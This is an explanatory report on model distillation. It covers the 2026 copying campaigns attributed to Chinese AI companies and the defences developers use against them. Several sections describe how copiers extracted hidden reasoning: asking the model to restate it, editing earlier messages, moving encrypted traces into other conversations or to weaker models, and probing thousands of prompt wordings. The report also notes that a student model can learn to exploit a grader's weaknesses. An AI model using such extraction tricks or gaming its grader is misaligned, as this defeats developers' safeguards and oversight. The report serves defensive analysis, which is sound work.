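The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's work. The student attempts the same task several times, and the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria. If four attempts score 9, 5, 4 and 2, the average is 5. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce the first attempt and less likely to produce the last two, in proportion to each score's distance from the average.

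A score takes only a few tokens, so grading can be cheaper than collecting full answers. The student also learns from its own attempts and may find methods the teacher would not have used. However, it may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, for example by writing longer answers if the grader scores them higher. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 and V3 models, had used Claude as this kind of grader.

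### How much a student gains

A strong model can improve a lot from training on a few well-chosen examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on questions, reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini. They tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and on 500 easier problems from the MATH benchmark.

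| Training examples | AIME problems solved | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 30 | 84.0% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 of 30 | 90.6% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 15 of 30 | 93.0% |
| All 59,000 | 16 of 30 | 92.8% |

Using all 59,000 examples instead of the best 1,000 made almost no difference. The student had probably learned most of the mathematics in pre-training, and the traces taught it to work through a problem at length.

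Distillation can also work better than reinforcement learning on the same base model. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems after large-scale reinforcement learning. The same base model solved 72.6% after training on about 800,000 examples generated by R1. This distillation was authorised because DeepSeek owned R1.

In an earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters often liked these models' answers as much as ChatGPT's, but the models improved little on tasks that the training data did not cover. They had copied ChatGPT's style better than its knowledge. The training data did not include the long reasoning traces that people copying models now want most, so the study is better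 evidence about copying knowledge than about copying reasoning.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), states that distillation produced significant gains in the company's own experiments, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns described below collected. It gives no figures for those gains.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

American developers published several counts of suspected copying in 2026. An exchange is one request and the model's response.

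| Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February | Over 3.4 million | Part of the same 24,000 | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Up to February | Over 13 million | Part of the same 24,000 | Anthropic, February |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Anthropic, September |
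| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Anthropic, September |
| People associated with Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" | 1 to 28 July | 16,000 attempts on the two busiest days | Over 4,000 on those days | OpenAI, September |
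| Nobody named | Reported in February | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Google, February |

The five counts in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, of which Alibaba accounts for four-fifths. The report also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax of copying but gives no exchange counts for them.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much training data a company obtained. A coding agent may send dozens of requests while fixing one bug, so 151 million exchanges could represent a few million tasks. Companies also used some exchanges for other work. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it already had, and that Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and other internal software.

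In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba nearly 29 million exchanges made through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). At least 122 million of the exchanges in the September count were therefore not in the June one. Alibaba may have sent far more requests in early summer, when traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, or Anthropic may have linked more of the older traffic to the company.

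OpenAI's count is much smaller because it covers only requests that matched a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found related activity across more than 15,000 users. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the company was not sure all of this activity belonged to one campaign. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

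Anthropic gave more of its reasons in February. It had matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's public product plans. Such evidence could be strong, but outsiders cannot check it without the underlying records. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek that month, telling lawmakers in a memo that the company was trying to "free-ride" on American models (The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026)).

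In February, Google's threat intelligence team described a broader group of copiers, reporting that it often saw extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. The campaign in the table tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, and Google said its systems recognised the attack as it happened.

Copying on this scale is affordable for a large company. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion. At $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.6's output at launch, that would cost about $3.8 million. The actual cost could be much higher, because customers also pay for the text they send, or lower, if the accounts used discounted subscriptions or stolen keys.

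### Proxies and fake accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that wants to use the API has to hide its location. It usually goes through a proxy service, known in the trade as a "transfer station". According to Anthropic's September report, these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and pay with fake or stolen cards. They also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers.

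A proxy service spreads its customers' requests over many accounts, and when the developer bans an account, another replaces it. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Several companies may share a network. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell which company sent which requests.

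Many people use proxy services only to get a chatbot or coding assistant that they cannot buy directly. Screening therefore has to distinguish a company collecting training data to copy a model from thousands of people doing ordinary work through the same accounts.

### Relayed requests and resold transcripts

Anthropic also accuses some companies of passing their own customers' requests to Claude. When a customer sent a request to Moonshot's model, Kimi, Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded it to Claude through a proxy network, returned Claude's answer as if it came from Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 relayed requests in one ten-day period.

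If this account is right, Moonshot's customers received answers from a leading model, which made Kimi look better, and the company collected realistic tasks with good answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also relayed requests from selected customers who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code.

According to Anthropic, Xiaomi answered customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations, and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Xiaomi had offered one MiMo model free for a limited period, and most of the requests to Claude began as the offer was ending. Anthropic suspects that the offer was partly a way to collect conversations. The timing alone does not prove this, because companies also run free trials to attract customers.

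Customers did not know where their data was going. One engineer at a Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords while using what appeared to be Kimi. DeepSeek relayed material from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry. The conversations Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. Anthropic, an American company, thinks these practices probably broke privacy laws as well as the companies' own terms. It could describe these cases because it had read the conversations itself.

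A company can also obtain Claude's answers without querying Claude, because some proxy services and other intermediaries save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts and that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax or other Chinese companies. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect conversations. The inference is plausible, but a reseller of foreign models could also make money from access fees.

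Copying a model is much harder to stop when a customer resells transcripts of its outputs. The customer may have asked ordinary questions at an ordinary rate, and banning the customer after the sale does not take the transcripts back from the buyer.

### Getting the reasoning as well as the answer

Because developers usually hide the full reasoning trace, copiers try to make the model write it out again. The simplest method is to ask for detailed reasoning in the visible answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba automatically added such an instruction to every request and converted the results into training data for its Qwen models. Another company tested more than 12,000 differently worded requests, most of which failed, and used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

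Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a weakness in how the API handled hidden reasoning between conversations. In August 2026, independent researchers reported a similar flaw affecting Claude, Gemini and GPT. OpenAI says it has blocked the method used against its models.

Copiers also follow new releases closely. When Anthropic launched a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

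### The joint advisory and its list of models

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government probably knew about this, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

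The agencies infer that distillation is important from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The campaigns show that the companies valued the data, but not how much it improved their models. Billions of tokens is also a small amount next to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, of which even ten billion copied tokens would equal less than 0.1%. That percentage understates the copied data's possible effect, because carefully chosen answers used late in training can affect a model far more than the same amount of web text.

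The details about DeepSeek contain a more obvious problem. The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of them came out after the first versions of R1 and V3:

| Release date | Model |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o |
| **December 2024** | **DeepSeek-V3** |
| **January 2025** | **DeepSeek-R1** |
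| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the names of any OpenAI models. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. In that case only GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

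The list is weak evidence about the models that made DeepSeek famous, even if DeepSeek did copy all 12 American models at some point. The agencies may have used "R1 and V3" to include the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025, such as V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. But they date R1 to early 2025, and the period they give ends before GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were available.

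The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the original V3 report, which multiplied 2.788 million GPU hours by $2 an hour and said that the result excluded earlier research and experiments. Distilling models released in 2025 cannot account for any of the costs left out, because V3 came out before them.

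The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under a permissive open-source licence. Anyone can run that model on their own computers and train on its answers without a fake account, so it is unclear what the agencies count as malicious.

None of this refutes the advisory's account of proxies and fake accounts, which agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI reported. However, the agencies may have drawn on the companies' reports, so the agreement may not be independent confirmation.

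### How much of the progress comes from copying

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September. A spokesperson said the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. This response defends distillation in general but does not address the specific claims about fake accounts and customers' data.

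The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Tian is not a neutral observer, since Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

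In 2025, DeepSeek addressed an earlier version of the accusation in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said it had not intentionally included data generated by OpenAI's models, although some of the web pages used for pre-training contained answers those models had written. The statement predates the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026.

The R1 paper also provides evidence that a company can train a model to reason well without copying another model's reasoning traces. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, checking its answers to maths and coding problems automatically. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from about 16% to over 70%. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not rule out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI outputs, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method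 suggested it had not needed to.

American companies see a larger role for copying. Anthropic argued in February that Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It used this claim to defend restrictions on chip exports, which it has long supported. The restrictions would look less effective if Chinese companies were catching up through their own research, so Anthropic has a political as well as a commercial interest in how their progress is explained. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that each copied generation of models leaves lasting gains in China, just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research.

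The best way to settle the dispute would be to train the same model with and without the copied data and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results. The available experiments suggest that copied traces can save a company with a good pre-trained model much of the work of teaching it to reason. The traces do not replace pre-training, which supplies most of the model's knowledge. Copying could therefore have contributed a lot to the Chinese models of 2026, but the public evidence does not show that it was central to their development.

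### Do copied models lack safeguards?

American developers also present distillation as a safety problem, but some state the danger more confidently than others. Anthropic wrote in February that copied models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September that its safeguards "do not transfer". OpenAI said only that someone could use extracted reasoning to train a model without preserving safeguards.

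Training on a model's outputs does not copy the filters that run on the developer's servers. The student model could learn refusals from examples, because they are part of the original model's behaviour, but a copier has little reason to collect refusals and will probably delete any it receives. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals that the student already had.

But a copied model need not be unrestricted, because the copier can add its own safeguards. Chinese companies that offer chatbots to the public must control their models' output, and DeepSeek reportedly used Claude to write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Those controls serve Chinese censorship, though, and may do little to prevent help with weapons or hacking.

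Independent tests have found weak safeguards in at least one accused company's model. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This does not show that copying caused the difference, since DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety training. A fair test would compare copied and independently trained models of similar ability from companies that took similar care with safety.

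More worryingly, harmless data may pass on dangerous abilities. Anthropic says its research found that models distilled from a leading model could help with biological or cyber threats even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible because better general reasoning helps with almost any task. If the finding holds, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to keep a copier from gaining dangerous skills. But Anthropic's report does not describe the experiments in enough detail for others to judge the size of the effect.

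Many of the accused companies also publish their models' weights, so anyone can remove their models' refusals, whether or not the developer copied another model. For these models, copying matters mainly because it may make them more capable.

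## Screening accounts and traffic for copying

Copying a model through its API often takes thousands of accounts. Developers try to keep copiers from opening accounts, recognise copying requests as they arrive, and work out which accounts belong to the same operator.

### Identity, payment and location checks

Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check. In February, Anthropic had already tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes most often used to set up fake accounts.

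Developers can also check payment details. One pool of Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, whose numbers a customer can generate and discard. Honest customers use virtual cards too, so using one justifies a closer look but isn't proof of copying. Neither check helps against a stolen API key, because the account belongs to a real customer who has already passed both.

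Anthropic also refuses commercial access in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A developer can enforce such a rule by checking the network address of each request, but residential proxies defeat this check by routing traffic through home connections elsewhere. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's proxy network, for example, appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Regional limits still make copying more expensive and push copiers towards shared proxy networks, which leave traces that investigators can use.

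### Why limits on each account are weak

A rate limit caps how much one account can use in a given time. It would stop a copier with a single account, but the campaigns that Anthropic described in September used far more:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
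| Moonshot's relayed requests, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

A programmer with a coding agent can easily send several hundred requests a day, so a daily limit of 200 per account would annoy many paying customers. Alibaba could still have kept up its peak rate by using 15,000 accounts, which a large proxy network could supply. To slow Moonshot's relay, the limit would have had to be below six requests a day, which would make the API useless to almost everyone. Some accounts would have been busier than these averages, and they may have carried other traffic too, but even five times Moonshot's average would look unremarkable.

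The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching for unusual patterns of use. Copiers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, so the agencies suggest comparing each account's usage with its subscription. For example, a plan meant for one person deserves attention if it is used day and night. The agencies also recommend looking for accounts with the throughput of a large business and for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, since most customers begin with small tests.

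All these patterns have innocent explanations. For example, a startup that moves its product from a competitor's API may reach its usage limit on the first day. Copiers also adapt. Manufacturing Business Technology lists "systematic quota and cost optimization" among the tactics in the advisory, along with software that automatically strips identifying metadata from requests.

### Classifying single requests

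A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, here ordinary requests and attempts at copying. It works best when the request itself shows that the sender is trying to copy the model. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic's two-stage classifier has blocked requests to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags.

Many copying requests look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete, transparent reasoning. An accountant could send the same prompt. It becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every method it lists for extracting reasoning also has benign uses. Collecting outputs for training can also be legitimate. CNAS notes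 that OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions.

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when copying is rare. Suppose a developer receives ten million requests, of which 0.1% are copying. Its classifier catches 90% of the copying requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones:

| | Copying requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
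| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 9,980,010 |

More than half of the 18,990 flagged requests are legitimate. If copying made up 1% of the traffic instead, about 90% of the flags would be correct. The same classifier's flags could therefore be quite reliable during a large copying campaign but mostly wrong when copying is rare.

Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, which 许 describes as close to that of its safeguard against helping with biological weapons. Neither 许 nor Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives the denominator. The denominator is usually all ordinary requests, as in the example, so a rate just under 0.1% would allow nearly 9,990 wrong flags. If Anthropic meant that fewer than 0.1% of *blocked* requests were innocent, there would be about nine wrong flags for every 9,000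 correct ones. It is safer to assume the usual definition, but customers need to know which one Anthropic used, because the two results differ about a thousandfold.

Copiers can also keep trying until a request gets through. OpenAI published its own defences in November, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to a machine-written summary on the Chinese site DoNews, tests with six attacking models extracted the reasoning behind the current request 22.9% of the time before OpenAI's latest changes and 0.9% afterwards. The changes included new training for the model as well as classifiers. At 0.9%, somebody who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 60% chance of at least one success:

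1 − (1 − 0.009)^100 ≈ 0.60.

Real attempts are not independent. Although one success does not produce a training set, it may reveal a technique that works again, as it did for the company that tested 12,000 wordings on Claude. Anthropic now sets stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, which slows this kind of search.

### Linking accounts to one operator

Developers can avoid most false alarms by judging operators instead of single requests. Suppose the ten million requests in the example come from 100,000 operators who send 100 each, and 100 of those operators use all their requests to copy the model. The developer investigates only operators with at least five flagged requests. A copier would have about 90 flagged requests. An ordinary operator would have 0.1 on average, and about one chance in 14 million of reaching five. The developer would find nearly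 all the copiers and almost certainly investigate nobody else.

This result assumes that the classifier's mistakes are random, but in practice the same customers will be wrongly flagged repeatedly. Suppose 100 of the ordinary operators are researchers who study how models reason, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of their requests. That would add only about 1,000 wrong flags, but about 98 of the researchers would reach five flags. Nearly half of the operators under investigation would then be innocent, so someone still has to review what a group of accounts is doing before closing the accounts.

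The calculation also assumes that the developer knows which requests come from the same operator. If each copier spread its 100 requests evenly over 50 accounts, each account would send two, so none could reach five flags.

Early academic detectors could miss copying spread across many accounts. *PRADA* (2019), by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, described a detector for extraction attacks on small models such as image classifiers. It measured how far each new query from a customer was from that customer's earlier ones. These distances roughly followed a bell curve for ordinary customers, but not for the artificial queries used in extraction attacks. The detector caught every attack the researchers tried, without false alarms. But it examined each customer separately and needed enough queries to detect a pattern, so a copier with thousands of accounts could keep each account below that number.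 Copiers of language models also send realistic tasks, which look much more like ordinary traffic than the artificial images used to test PRADA did.

More recent research gives another reason to look at many requests together. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on data that anyone can easily get from current APIs, then applied reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning improved as much as with more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. If this holds for the leading models, a classifier that looks only for attempts to extract hidden reasoning will miss copiers who no longer need it. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that batch-level defences could be more effective.

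Investigators link accounts through details that operators find hard to vary. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and coordinated their timing, apparently to spread the load. Moonshot was harder to spot because it used several types of account.

In a case from Anthropic's September report, a single link to banned accounts exposed an operator. Someone had opened an account with a randomly generated email address and was using it through anonymous American infrastructure to draft a grant application for virus research. The operator logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

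This example also shows the danger of linking accounts too broadly, because a relay's customers may have nothing else in common. Shared infrastructure can justify closing the relay, since resale breaks the terms of use, but it can't show which customers were collecting training data.

### Closing accounts quickly and together

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许. OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands a week, according to the DoNews summary.

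Banning accounts quickly matters because copiers replace them. To maintain the 3,500 accounts it used at its peak, Alibaba would have needed 250 new ones a day if each had lasted two weeks, and 42,000 a day if each had lasted two hours. A copier who expects a quick ban can send requests faster from each new account, but the joint advisory recommends watching for this kind of immediate heavy use.

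When a developer bans accounts one at a time, the copier can also learn how it is being detected. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies use software that automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks one. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. This did not fully work against Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000.

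### Sharing indicators between companies

Someone copying a model can split their requests so that no developer or cloud platform sees many of them. For example, a company could send a quarter of its requests directly to the model's developer, a quarter through each of two cloud platforms, and the rest through an aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each of the four would see only a quarter of the company's requests, and the three intermediaries may know things about the accounts that the developer doesn't.

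A copying campaign can also use models from competing developers. In one operation, Zhipu used another American developer's model to solve security challenges and Claude mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic could see the grading and the other company could see the solutions, so their combined records showed a complete system for producing training data.

The joint advisory recommends comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. In practice, companies share indicators such as network addresses, account details and the wording of repeated prompts. Anthropic announced in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Some of those partners had seen the same operators on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic attribute the campaigns. DoNews reports that OpenAI also shares indicators.

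Neither company has published how many copiers these exchanges exposed, so the value of the exchanges is hard to judge. Some indicators go out of date within hours, because a proxy service can change its addresses and email accounts cheaply. Prompt templates and payment links probably last longer. Sharing can also spread wrong indicators, and an innocent customer could lose access to several companies' models at once. Competition law also affects what rivals may tell each other about customers.

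### How much less copiers obtain

In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. The reduction reflects restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning as well as classifiers and bans, so it doesn't show how much screening contributed.

The estimate is also Anthropic's own. A developer can count only the copying it recognises, and its data can't be used to tell a copier who has learned to avoid detection from one who has given up. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic also acknowledges that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tested all the new protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

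A cut of this size may still leave a copier with enough data to be useful. If it had applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have got through. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 well-chosen examples to improve a model's mathematics substantially. A copier who wants a broad range of skills needs many more examples, and a small, damaged collection is harder to filter, but the amount of copied data can still fall much faster than its usefulness.

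### What screening costs customers

Identity checks require users to give documents to an AI company or its contractor. This is a minor nuisance for a large business but a serious risk for a journalist or dissident who uses a chatbot under another name. Checks triggered only by a warning sign affect fewer people, though someone with an unusual network connection may face them repeatedly.

Linking accounts also requires records. A developer can't find the same prompt in thousands of accounts if it deletes each request after answering it, as its agreements with some business customers require. Anthropic reports that state-linked researchers abused these "zero data retention" agreements, and argues that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires some data retention and checks on users' institutions. The same reasoning applies to copying, but a hospital or law firm would have to give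 up confidentiality because of what other customers did. Keeping only payment details and request times would be a partial compromise, since investigators could see which accounts work together but not what they were asking for.

AI researchers are especially likely to trigger safeguards by mistake, because their work resembles that of a competitor. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against some requests about developing leading language models. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard only in a 319-page safety document and did not tell customers when it acted. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers. A researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard made an answer worse may blame the model or publish a false result about it.

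Anthropic reversed this policy within days. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The company now called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that customers would see every switch to the weaker Opus 4.8. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. The argument for hiding safeguards is strongest against copiers, because they test safeguards systematically, but customers who are wrongly flagged can't appeal a decision they don't know about.

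Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged customers for some requests that Claude refuses before producing any output. The charge applies to three categories of refusal: biology, the development of leading language models, and the extraction of reasoning. These requests also count towards the customer's rate limit. Other refusals before any output remain free.

The charge is a weak deterrent to a well-funded copier. At $5 per million input tokens, testing 12,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $60, and someone with a stolen card would pay nothing. At the scale of Alibaba's peak, three million blocked requests of that length would cost $15,000 a day, which a large company could still afford. A legitimate user whose coding agent sends 100,000 tokens of context with each request would lose 50 cents every time the classifier wrongly blocked one. Refunding confirmed mistakes would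 remove most of this unfairness without making attacks cheaper.

Anthropic has stricter rules on editing earlier parts of a conversation for API accounts created since 31 August 2026. According to its support page, the most likely reason a customer would have to change their software is that it shortens old messages to save space. Treating new accounts as riskier makes sense when copiers constantly replace theirs, but it also gives proxy services a reason to steal or buy older ones.

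Screening also reduces developers' revenue. Anthropic told investors that customers who broke any of its rules, not only those against copying, provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The company says it has turned away meaningful revenue from distillers, covering trillions of tokens. 许 reports that Anthropic admits doing nothing would be easier, since copiers are paying customers, and that it wants other developers to build similar defences so that copiers can't move to a less protected model.

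## Making API outputs less useful for copying

A copier who gets past a developer's screening still receives only what the API returns, so developers also try to make those outputs less useful as training data. They can do little to final answers without also making them less useful to customers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where leaving out steps would hinder a copier but would hinder a researcher who needed the proof just as much. Developers have therefore concentrated on the reasoning trace, which many customers never read.

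### How developers hide the trace

The APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. A trace of several thousand tokens might become a few sentences that name the main steps.

The model itself still needs the full trace. A language model keeps nothing in memory between requests, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time, and an agent halfway through a long task works better if the model can see its earlier reasoning. Developers solve this by giving the customer an encrypted copy of the trace:

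1. The customer's software sends a request, and the model writes a trace and an answer.
2. The server encrypts the trace with a key that only the developer holds. It returns the answer, the encrypted trace and sometimes a summary.
3. The software adds the next message and sends everything back, including the encrypted trace, which it can't read.
4. The server decrypts the trace and gives it to the model with the rest of the conversation.

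### Why encryption was not enough

Encryption stops people without the key from reading the trace, but in step 4 the server decrypts it for whoever sent the request. The readable trace is then in the model's input, so copiers only had to get the model to repeat it.

One way to expose the reasoning in an encrypted trace was to change the conversation around it. According to Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking*, a user could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the messages before the trace. In the campaign that OpenAI linked to people associated with Moonshot, the operators moved encrypted traces into other conversations and had them written out there.

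Another way to extract hidden reasoning was to send it to a different model. Javaheri and colleagues describe research by Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who sent a leading model's encrypted traces to a cheaper model from the same family. The cheaper model wrote them out word for word. Training the leading model to keep its reasoning secret does not help if an older or smaller model can read the same trace and has weaker safeguards.

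### Tying a trace to its conversation

Both companies now check that a trace comes back with the conversation that produced it. One way to do this is to store a hash of the earlier conversation inside the encrypted trace. With the toy hash function used earlier for training data, a conversation that is just the word "cat" has the hash 65. If a copier changes it to "dog", the server calculates 55, which doesn't match the stored 65, and rejects the trace. The copier can't change the stored hash without the key, provided the encryption also detects tampering, as modern methods do.

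| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The customer changes an earlier part of the conversation | The API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to have the affected traces removed | The API discards the traces that come after the change |
| The customer sends the trace to a weaker model | Restricted | Blocked for older models with weaker protection |
| Where the conversation check applies | All accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only newer accounts on four other models | GPT-6.2 |

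On four of its models, Anthropic also ties each trace to the account that created it, or to linked accounts such as those of the same organisation. If Anthropic bans a copier's account, the copier can't use a new account to carry on with the saved traces. This also protects customers who accidentally publish a conversation, because a stranger can't use the API to read the private information in the conversation's traces.

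The conversation check can disrupt ordinary software. Many agents shorten old messages, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task, all of which alter the conversation that precedes a trace. If the API drops the trace, the model has to redo its reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can produce a worse answer. Both companies offer a tool that shortens a conversation without losing the later reasoning. A developer who built an agent before these changes may still have to rewrite part of it.

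### How much less reasoning leaks

OpenAI's internal test from November, mentioned in the previous section, also covered reasoning from earlier requests. The six attacking models had only the information an outside customer would have, and they adapted to the responses they received. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives the average success rates:

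| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Collecting 1,000 traces would have taken about 1,900 attempts at the old rate for earlier requests. At the new rate, it would take about 500,000, which would be expensive and easy to notice.

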